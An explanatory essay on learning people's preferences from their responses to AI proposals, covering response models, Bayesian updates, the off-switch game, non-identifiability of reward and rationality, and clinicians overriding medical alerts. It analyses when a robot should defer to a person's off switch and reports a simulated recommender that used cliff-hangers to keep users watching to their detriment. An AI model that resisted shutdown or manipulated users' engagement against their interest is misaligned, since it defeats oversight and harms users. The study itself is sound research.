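# Revealed and enduring preferences when an AI learns from people's choices

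## What a response to a proposal can and cannot show

A decision-support system is software that advises a person but leaves the decision to them. Many such systems also record what the user does with the advice and learn from it what to suggest next. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes an early example, a calendar assistant. Suppose such an assistant proposes moving a meeting from 3 p.m. to 8 a.m., and the user clicks "accept". Her click is evidence about what she wants, but how strong that evidence is depends on why she clicked.

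Her click doesn't show why she accepted the early meeting. She may like early meetings, or she may have no opinion about the hour and trust the assistant to have checked everyone's diary. She may never have read the message, or she may have read it and found refusing awkward because her manager would see.

People who use real assistants describe similar motives. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI that suggested text, most participants recalled accepting a suggestion because they broadly agreed with it, and the interface made accepting the easiest option. Refusals are just as hard to interpret. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a user study in which participants turned down suggestions with reasonable content because they came too early, too late or at a bad moment.

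### The action chosen, the preference and the better action

A *proposal* is an action, edit, recommendation or item that a system presents to a person. The *response* is whatever the person does after seeing it, whether that is accepting, modifying, refusing, ignoring or rating it.

In economics, a *revealed preference* is the preference that an observer infers from a person's choice, assuming that people choose what they prefer among their options. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. According to Econlib, an online economics library, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. He also proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to mental states, though most economists have not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

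Machine learning adopted the method. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it through systems that learn from demonstrations or ratings, and through recommender systems, whose designers often assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

The inference can fail even when the chooser is attentive and knows what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She would like the apple but takes nothing, to be polite. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer who saw only the first choice would conclude that Erna prefers no fruit to an apple. Her two choices together break a consistency condition that economists commonly assume, which is that someone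 who picks an option from a larger set should still pick it when an unchosen alternative is removed. A user who accepts 8 a.m. so as not to seem difficult is also being polite, and an observer who ignores this will misread her preference too.

The assistant could also ask. A *stated preference* is one a person reports in words, ratings of importance or instructions, such as the calendar setting "no meetings before ten". Stated preferences can also be wrong. Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) often mentioned quality and personalisation to explain when they wanted an AI's help with an email, but neither factor predicted which emails they chose help with.

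An *enduring preference* may underlie both a person's choices and their statements. Such a preference holds across times, framings and proposals, and the person endorses it on reflection. Some researchers doubt that people always have one, since they may construct preferences when asked. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, illustrate the difference in stability with food. A fast-food restaurant across the street may change what someone wants to eat right now, but it will not change their wish to be someone who eats healthily.

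The *better action* is the one that actually serves the person's goals best. It can differ from the action she prefers, because her preferences among actions depend on her beliefs, which can be false. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Her choice may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about risk rather than a taste for it.

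All of this can happen with a single meeting. Suppose the user was between two calls when she accepted a proposal to move a meeting from 3 p.m. to 8 a.m., and she didn't read the message. On a quiet day she would say that she keeps her mornings for writing and wants meetings after lunch, so her enduring preference is to leave this one at 3 p.m. But the meeting is meant to get a budget signed, and she doesn't know that the colleague who signs budgets is in only from 10 a.m. to noon that day, so 11 a.m. would serve her goals best. An assistant that takes her click at face value will record that she likes 8 a.m.

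No response to this proposal could have shown a preference for 11 a.m., because the assistant did not offer it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this gap in terms of causal inference. Each person has a potential response to every pair of options a system might have shown, but the system observes only the response to the pair it did show. Any conclusion about the other pairs depends on an assumption about how responses arise.

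### The response model

That assumption is the *response model*, a rule that gives the probability of each response for a given preference, proposal and situation:

P(response | preference, proposal, situation)

The vertical bar means "given". A system that counts every acceptance as a sign of liking also has a response model, an extreme one in which people accept only what they like.

The most common response model in machine learning is the logistic rule, which researchers also call the Bradley-Terry model after a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In this rule the chance of choosing an option rises with its advantage in value over the alternative. Write d for the value of meeting at 8 a.m. minus the value of meeting at 3 p.m., as the user sees them. Then

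P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where β (beta) measures how closely choices follow value. With β at 1 and no difference in value, the user accepts half the time. An advantage of 1 for the early hour raises the figure to 73%, an advantage of 2 to 88%, and a disadvantage of 1 lowers it to 27%. If β is zero she chooses at random whatever the values are, and as β grows very large she always takes the option she values more.

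Economists call the same formula binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. For more than two options it becomes the multinomial logit or Boltzmann model, in which the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value. Developers also use the rule to train many chatbots. Annotators compare two answers to the same question, and a program fits a *reward model*, a learned function that scores answers by predicted human preference. The program looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable under the logistic rule.

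*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the approach to corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off, treating each as an approximately rational choice given what the person wants. But a designer has to specify which options the person was choosing among, and may get them wrong if nobody displayed them. With the calendar, for example, if the user saw her options as 8 a.m. or 3 p.m., accepting 8 a.m. is evidence only that she likes it at least as much as 3 p.m. If she could easily have typed in any other hour, and considered doing so, accepting is evidence that she prefers 8 a.m. to every other hour.

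The logistic rule also assumes that mistakes are random noise that favours neither accepting nor rejecting, so a person who is indifferent accepts half of the proposals she sees. But inattention, trust and awkwardness all make people more likely to accept. A model with no term for this bias will overestimate how much people like the proposals.

### One click, worked through

Bayes' rule determines how far a response should move an estimate. Suppose that before the user responds, the assistant puts the probability that she likes early meetings at 0.5, and that she accepts an 8 a.m. proposal with probability 0.9 if she likes early meetings and 0.3 if she does not. If she doesn't like them, she accepts only when she trusts the assistant, overlooks the message or feels unable to refuse.

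The arithmetic is easiest with a hundred users like her. Fifty like early meetings, and 45 of those accept. Of the fifty who do not, 15 accept. That makes 60 acceptances, 45 of them from people who like early meetings, and 45 out of 60 is 0.75. As a formula:

P(likes early | accepts) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Suppose instead that she accepts 90% of everything the assistant proposes, whether she likes it or not. Then 45 users in each group accept, so the fraction is 45 out of 90 and the estimate stays at 0.5. The same click now gives the assistant no information about whether she likes the proposal.

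The plain logistic rule gives a third answer. If she would like or dislike the early hour equally strongly, and she accepts with probability 0.9 when she likes it, then by the rule's symmetry she accepts with probability 0.1 when she dislikes it. One acceptance then raises the estimated probability that she likes it to 0.9.

| Assumed response model | Accepts if she likes early meetings | Accepts if she does not | Estimate after an acceptance | Estimate after a refusal |
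|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic rule, equal and opposite values | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Some pull towards accepting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Accepts 90% of everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

What the assistant learns thus depends on its response model as much as on the data. The middle row also shows that acceptance and refusal may not be equally strong evidence. When a person tends to accept proposals, an acceptance is weak evidence that they like the proposal, but a refusal is still fairly strong evidence that they dislike it, because they refused despite that tendency.

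More data will not correct a wrong model. Suppose a user accepts 90% of proposals whether or not she likes them, but the assistant assumes the middle row. After ten proposals for early meetings, she will typically have accepted nine and refused one. Each acceptance multiplies the assistant's odds that she likes early meetings by 3 (0.9/0.3), and the refusal divides them by 7 (0.7/0.1). If the odds start even, they end at about 2,800 to 1, so the assistant is more than 99.9% sure of a preference for which it has no evidence.

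The assistant would also see no sign of a poor fit, because its model predicts that someone who loves early meetings accepts nine proposals in ten, and this user did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, explains that if the assumption linking behaviour to preference is wrong, the estimated preferences will be wrong even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that favouring simpler models cannot rule out absurd explanations, such as the hypothesis that people systematically choose what they want least. For example, a user who hated early meetings and always acted against her own wishes would leave the same record as one who loved them.

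The error is harmless for some purposes. An assistant that only has to predict whether she will accept the next 8 a.m. proposal does not need to know why she accepts. The error matters when circumstances change. If the assistant begins to book meetings without asking, for instance, her habit of clicking "accept" is no longer evidence of whether she will be content with her week. According to the 2026 survey, only some predictions about changed circumstances remain valid under different assumptions about preferences.

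An assistant can test part of its response model by varying what it proposes. If the user accepts 8 a.m., noon and 5 p.m. equally often, she is probably accepting out of habit, whatever the time, and the designer can correct the model. But her favourite hour is still unknown. The meetings she books when nobody has proposed a time would be better evidence.

Another approach is to discount responses that look unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried this when training language models. They used test questions designed to provoke known errors of judgement, paired a sound answer to each with a biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A second language model estimated how likely each recorded preference was to reflect a bias, and the training procedure lowered β for the suspect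 ones. The resulting model chose the sound answers more often than one trained without the adjustment. A calendar assistant could similarly discount clicks that arrive half a second after the message.

The experiment is good evidence that changing the response model can produce a better result from the same data. It is weaker evidence about real annotators, because the researchers constructed the biased preferences themselves. Their bias detector also needed a small set of labelled examples for each kind of bias, so some knowledge of the right answers had to come from outside the recorded choices. Lowering β reduces the influence of a suspect choice but doesn't show what the person would have chosen with a clear head.

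Outside a worked example, people's reasons for a response are mixed. A user who skims a message may also trust whoever sent it. The nine cases below separate these reasons, and range from a formal game to medicine, the courts, social feeds and chatbots. Each isolates either one source of the gap between what people do, what they want and what is better for them, or one condition under which that gap closes.

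## The off-switch game: when a refusal is good evidence, and when it is not

The simplest formal model of learning from a response is a game between a person and a robot over one proposed action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to study when a robot that serves a person has reason to let her switch it off. The robot moves first. It can carry out the action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch.

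Let U be the value of the action to her, where switching off has a value of zero. She knows U when she decides. The robot has only probabilities for the values U might take, and its goal is to do as well for her as it can.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring to her therefore yields U in the good cases and zero in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). Without asking, the robot can do no better than the larger of E[U], the average value of acting, and zero, the value of switching off. Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below zero, its average cannot be below either of them:

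E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here the information is her response, which reveals whether U is positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops every harmful action.

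### A person who makes mistakes

Now let her give the wrong response at rate e, whether the action is good or harmful. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Before the person responds, the chance that the action is harmful is 40%. Bayes' rule gives the strength of a refusal as evidence at each error rate e. That strength exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4.

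| Her error rate | Average value of deferring | Chance of harm after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 100% |
| 10% | 5 | 86% |
| 20% | 4 | 73% |
| 40% | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 40% |

If she errs 50% of the time, her refusals are no evidence, since she stops good and harmful actions equally often. Between 40% and 50%, a refusal is evidence of harm, but too weak to act on, because the action is still more likely to be good than harmful. The threshold is 40% because a robot that always acts is wrong 40% of the time. With equal stakes on both sides, it should defer only to someone who errs less often than that.

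She may also make one kind of error more often than the other. If she allows every good action but also half of the harmful ones, deferring is worth 4, the same as in the 20% row, but each refusal proves that the action was harmful. For the calendar user who accepts 90% of everything, deferring is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, slightly less than the 2 from acting without asking.

In this example she errs as often over large stakes as over small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the logistic rule, with U as the difference in value, so that her mistakes are concentrated where little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the robot's next best option is

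σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average slope of her response, or how much her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is unsure and her responses follow the action's value closely. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so the toddler pressing a red button would be almost no evidence about whether to stop.

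A designer could make the robot defer more often by programming it to be less sure of U. But in simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty led to a greater loss when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. Some of these must describe how the person errs, so the robot needs a source of information about those errors.

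### Can the robot learn the error rate by watching?

Suppose the robot has proposed 1,000 actions, each worth +10 or −10, and the person has allowed 580 of them. Each row below predicts exactly that count.

| Share of proposals that are good | Her error rate | Value of acting unasked | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| 42% | 100% | −1.6 | −5.8 |

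The robot should defer in the first two rows, act in the third, and switch off in the last rather than follow her. A designer who knew that 60% of proposals were good could work out from the count that the error rate is 10%. But the designer would then already know something about her preferences, which the robot was supposed to learn.

Asking about the same action twice helps a little. A person who errs at random 10% of the time contradicts herself in 18% of pairs of responses, so the robot can distinguish her from someone who never errs. But a person who errs 90% of the time contradicts herself just as often, and a person who makes the same mistake every time never contradicts herself.

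Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner, the decision rule that turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function can be combined with some planner to produce exactly that behaviour.

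Three of these combinations are especially easy to construct. A user might stop every proposal for an early meeting and allow every one for a late meeting. She may be rational and want late meetings. She may be anti-rational, like the earlier user who always acted against her own wishes, and want early ones. Or she may want nothing and respond out of fixed habit. All three explanations fit every response she has given or will give, so watching her in more situations cannot show which is true.

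Scientists normally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward function and planner together. Running the planner on the reward function must reproduce her behaviour, so the length of the shortest program that produces that behaviour is roughly a minimum for every explanation. The three accounts above are close to this minimum because each adds only a line or two of code. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length, made by reversing the sign of the rewards and reversing the planner to match.

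They prove this, given a programming language in which such operations are short. They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, but offer this only as a conjecture. Their evidence is how much detail a full account of human error would need. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of every such bias.

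Separating reward from planner matters even for a system that predicts responses perfectly. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender whose users responded both to what they enjoyed and to tricks such as cliff-hangers. A version that knew everything about the users and picked the video they were most likely to finish got them to finish 77% of its picks, but left them an average of 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A version that picked the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. Gorman and Armstrong chose the strength of the tricks and the value of the users' time, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not measure it in real feeds.

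Ordinary models of human error leave ambiguities similar to those raised by the anti-rational user. According to *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), several of economists' models of imperfectly rational choice have more than one version that fits the same data, even when the analyst has seen choices from every possible menu.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) describe another case in *From Observation to Intervention*. They model a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns from how well each one turns out. If she misses one success in five, an option that succeeds 50% of the time will seem to her to succeed 40% of the time, and she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 40% of the time. In simulations, programs that classified users as biased or unbiased from their choices alone were right 50% of the time, no better than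 chance. The proof assumes that the observer sees the choices but not their outcomes.

### Assumptions about error, and evidence beyond choices

People constantly judge what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. In Gorman and Armstrong's example, someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that is not a good thing. A designer can build such assumptions into a response model.

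*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers preferences from choices while allowing for false beliefs and temptation. In one example, a simulated agent eats out three times, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that treats all mistakes as random noise infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The paper's model also allows for an agent that sets out for the café but gives in when it passes the doughnut shop, because it overweights immediate pleasures. (The model divides the value of a pleasure at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.) Under this model, the probability that the agent prefers the café is 0.59.

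Human judges reason in a similar way. Evans and colleagues showed 120 participants a related case in which earlier trips suggested a preference for the café, and the participants rated temptation as the best explanation of the detour. This supports the assumption as a description of how people interpret each other. But a probability of 0.59 is barely better than even, and it depends on the designer as well as the data, because it rises as the designer assigns a lower initial probability to random noise.

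*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes a specific model of how people ration their attention. In its benchmark case, this assumption lets an analyst recover part of what people value, and how much effort attention takes, even if their beliefs are wrong and unknown to the analyst. Other parts of their values are much harder to recover without knowing those beliefs.

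More observation of the same kind cannot replace an assumption. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this when two possible worlds would produce the same archive of past behaviour but require different actions. Any method that uses only the archive will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the archive is. Reliable statements of preference, experiments, or a good reason to rule out one world can settle which action is right. In the off-switch game, the robot could ask the person why she pressed the button, though it would then need a model of how reliable her explanations are.

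Biechy and colleagues designed an experiment for users with confirmation bias, who discount the failures of an option they already trust. The observer makes the trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user abandons it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two types became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the observer also dictated the user's choices, and after 27 if it did not. The test can fail for the user who overlooks some successes, since she sees failures accurately. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users, and say designers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that users have agreed to, with counter-evidence the users can check.

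### How wrong can a response model be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a mostly hopeful answer. They first showed that a tiny deviation from the assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, if an adversary places the deviation at exactly the actions the observer sees. They then gave a condition that rules such cases out:

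average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the assumed probabilities of each action are from the real ones, and c is a positive constant. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly requires behaviour to follow reward without reversals. For example, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn a chocolate lover towards vanilla. When this condition holds, improving the response model lowers the limit on the error.

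The researchers also tested this with ten people playing a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed short of the pad. An observer who assumed they were near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land, and the error shrank steadily as the researchers brought the observer's model of the players closer to their real behaviour. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect, because the only unknown was the position of the pad.

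Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less hopeful. They point out that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between reward functions, and assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Two reward functions that are both close to zero are numerically close, but they can still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore compare reward functions by how they rank courses of action.

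By that measure, the common models are not robust to any error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards. Suppose her rate is 0.9, so that a reward one step away is worth 0.9 times as much to her as the same reward now. A bonus of 9 now and a penalty of 10 at the next step then cancel out, so we cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward function contains such a pair. At a rate of 0.91 they no longer cancel. Because the hidden bonuses and penalties could be of any size, even a slightly wrong rate can lead to a badly wrong reward function.

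An error in β, which measures how closely choices follow value, is harmless by the same standard. Halving β in the logistic rule doubles every inferred difference in value but leaves the ranking unchanged. So a robot in the off-switch game could misjudge how noisy a person is and still learn which actions she likes, as long as her errors are logistic noise.

The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume away much of the ambiguity and study average error. A designer who already knows most of what a person wants is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues study. There have also been large practical successes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its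 routes by 16–24%.

The kind of error also matters. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. An observer who assumed the person was making ordinary random errors concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) covers mistakes about which options the person had. A robot may infer that a shopper values flashy packaging when she could not evaluate the cheaper product. In the most extreme case, the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

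### A person who is still learning what she likes

So far the person has known the value of each option, even if she chose badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is a film viewer who tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best. She learns how rewarding each film was after watching it, while the recommender sees only what she watched. Her early choices are therefore poor evidence of her preferences, which the recommender has to infer while she is still discovering them.

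They first assume only that she is a *no-regret learner*. Her regret, the total value she has lost by not always choosing her best option, may keep growing, but the average loss per choice must shrink towards zero. They prove that, for this viewer, simply recommending whatever she chose last finds the best option. If values lie between 0 and 1, this method's total loss is at most one unit more than a fixed limit on her own total loss.

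A viewer who watches only thrillers may find comedies almost as good or dislike them intensely, and her choices would be the same either way. No method can recover her full set of values from such a record, however long it is. A recommender that had run out of thrillers would have no basis for choosing what to suggest instead.

Their second viewer never settles on one option. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which extends the logistic rule to several options, using her current estimates of how much she likes each genre. Those estimates approach the truth over time, so even her less frequent choices are informative. Suppose that in the long run she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. If β is 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than documentaries.

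Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works even though the record includes her early, uninformed choices. If her estimates improve fast enough, the recommender's average error also shrinks towards zero. This requires that the recommender knows β and that she has tried every option at least once. The guarantee weakens when she chooses some option very rarely. They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for a different measure of error, which compares her long-run choice probabilities with those implied by the recommender's estimates.

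Both results assume that she learns successfully. A viewer with confirmation bias may not, because she can keep discounting disappointments from a genre she already believes she likes. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user has a positive probability of permanently settling on a worse option. In one of their simulations, biased users had lost 17 times as much value as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices. The genre such a viewer ends up watching may not be the one she would most enjoy, or even indicate which one that is.

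## Doctors who accept or override treatment recommendations

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another medicine. The doctor can change the order, or *override* the warning and go ahead. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such warnings and found average override rates from 46% to 96%.

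Many researchers take these rates as a sign that the warning systems have failed. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen the drugs because doctors often dismiss their alerts. False alarms can also get doctors into the habit of overriding warnings, including valid ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

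Others think overrides contain information about what doctors want. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In many overrides, the doctor also partly agrees with the advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The two most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have picked whichever reason let them close the alert fastest. But if even half of the doctors who gave these reasons meant them, a system that logs every override as a refusal will often be wrong about what the doctor thought of the advice.

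### Three clinicians and one recommendation

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose training recommendation software on clinicians' overrides. A clinician who declines a recommendation and does something else has in effect compared two treatments for a real patient, much as an annotator compares two chatbot answers. Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, which has such a system in use. Their paper describes a framework but does not include validation results, which they plan to report separately.

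Their example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. The software proposes starting it. Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts the recommendation. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that the guidelines favour the drug but has never started a patient on it by himself, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Clinician C is also new to the job and accepts the recommendation, as she does with 95% of them.

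Only A assessed the proposal, so a simple count of two votes for the drug and one against is misleading. C's acceptance, like that of the calendar user who accepts 90% of everything, is almost no evidence for the drug. B refused because he doubted his own skill rather than the drug.

Singh and colleagues distinguish five kinds of override, each of which should change a different part of the system.

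| Kind of override | Why the clinician departs from the advice | Example | What the system should update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something that is missing from the record | The patient admits to skipping a medicine | Its description of the patient |
| Judgment | Has the same facts but disagrees | An internist declines the drug because potassium is too high | The reward model |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | No time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing |
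| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | Clinician B refers the patient | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer which kind each one is. This is a medical case of what researchers who study social feeds call the inversion problem. Singh and colleagues suggest four clues: what the clinician did instead, what they have overridden before, whether skilled colleagues accept the same advice, and any reason they select from a short list. These clues can leave several explanations open. For example, B might refer a patient to cardiology because he lacks confidence or because his clinic requires it.

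A doctor may also override a recommendation to start a drug because the clinic earns more from referrals. When insurers pay for each visit, a referral brings in money and spares the clinician some liability. A contract that pays for good results rewards starting the drug promptly. Singh and colleagues therefore let the value of a treatment depend on the contract as well as the patient. This may improve predictions of clinicians' choices, but it also mixes the clinic's finances into a score that is supposed to identify good treatment. They acknowledge that a system trained under badly designed contracts will learn the wrong lessons, however sophisticated it is.

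### When most clinicians decline the better treatment

Suppose 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline the heart drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that counts responses will treat the drug as a poor choice and stop proposing it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. It puts good but difficult treatments at risk, and the system may never correct it, because clinicians cannot accept a proposal they no longer see.

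Their remedy is a logistic rule in which β, the closeness with which choices follow value, rises with skill:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(κ)d)), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here d is the value of the recommended treatment minus the value of what the clinician would otherwise do. κ (kappa) is the clinician's skill in that area of medicine, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants.

The paper gives no values for the constants, so this illustration uses β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 3 and d = 1. A skilled clinician with κ = 0.9 has a β of 3.2 and accepts with probability 96%. A less skilled one with κ = 0.2 has a β of 1.1 and accepts with probability 75%. Even a clinician with no skill (κ = 0) accepts with probability 62%.

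The formula therefore cannot produce the situation it is meant to correct. If the drug is better, d is positive, and acceptance stays above 50% however unskilled the clinician is. With the numbers above, 15 skilled and 35 unskilled clinicians would produce about nine overrides on average, but the example has 35. In another illustration, Singh and colleagues suppose that 55% of mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% of early-career ones override the drug. Neither figure is possible under the formula if the drug is better.

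The paper later divides skill into two parts: whether the clinician can carry out the treatment safely (*execution capability*), and whether the clinician's usual practice aims at the patient's long-term health. The acceptance formula is missing execution capability, and the paper leaves adding it to future work. The paper also gives capability overrides less weight in training, which limits the damage they do but leaves the predicted acceptance rate above one half.

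One way to repair the formula would be to subtract a term h for how hard or risky the treatment seems to the clinician:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βd − h)))

When h is 2.5, the unskilled clinician's chance of accepting falls from 75% to 20%, which matches the 80% override rate in the illustration. A skilled clinician with an h of zero still accepts 96% of the time.

The new term brings back a problem from the off-switch game. A low acceptance rate could mean that the treatment is difficult or that it is bad, and we cannot tell which from one group's responses. We can tell from skilled clinicians' responses if we assume that they find the treatment easy. An experiment would be more convincing. Singh and colleagues suggest showing clinicians like B the relevant laboratory values and a dosing schedule beside the recommendation. If acceptance then rose sharply, the low rate was probably due to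 difficulty.

B may also have been right to refer the patient, because a drug that helps when an experienced clinician manages it could do harm when a nervous beginner does. In the paper, a treatment's value depends on the patient and the contract, but not on who carries it out.

Even with the wrong acceptance formula, the system can sometimes rank the treatments correctly, because training gives more weight to skilled clinicians. If β acts only as a weight, the 15 acceptances outweigh the 35 overrides when each acceptance counts more than 35/15 (about 2.3) times as much as an override. In the example above, the ratio of the weights is 3.2/1.1, or about 2.9, so the system keeps recommending the drug. With β₀ at 1 and β₁ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.3, and the system stops recommending the drug, as before.

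The system must also learn which clinicians are skilled. It alternates between rating clinicians by how well the current reward model predicts their responses and using those ratings to update the reward model. If it starts out scoring the drug as worse than referral, the 35 who decline will look skilled, the 15 experts will look incompetent, and the next update will strengthen the error. If it starts out scoring the drug as better, the ratings and the reward model can be just as consistent with each other.

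Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They would start with estimates of doctors' skill based on credentials and experience, and reject any reward model that gives higher scores to treatments associated with worse patient outcomes. Both safeguards rely on information from outside the overrides, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Clinician C's 95% acceptance rate fits a κ of about 0.8, so on good recommendations she looks almost as expert as A. Only her acceptance of bad recommendations would show that she is less expert. Singh and colleagues list this problem among several that their design does not automatically prevent. Another is that skilled clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify.

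### What clinicians do with advice in intensive care

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good setting for studying how doctors respond to advice because the right treatment is often unclear. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, some treatment strategies lead to fewer deaths than others, but clinicians can't necessarily know which is better when they have to choose.

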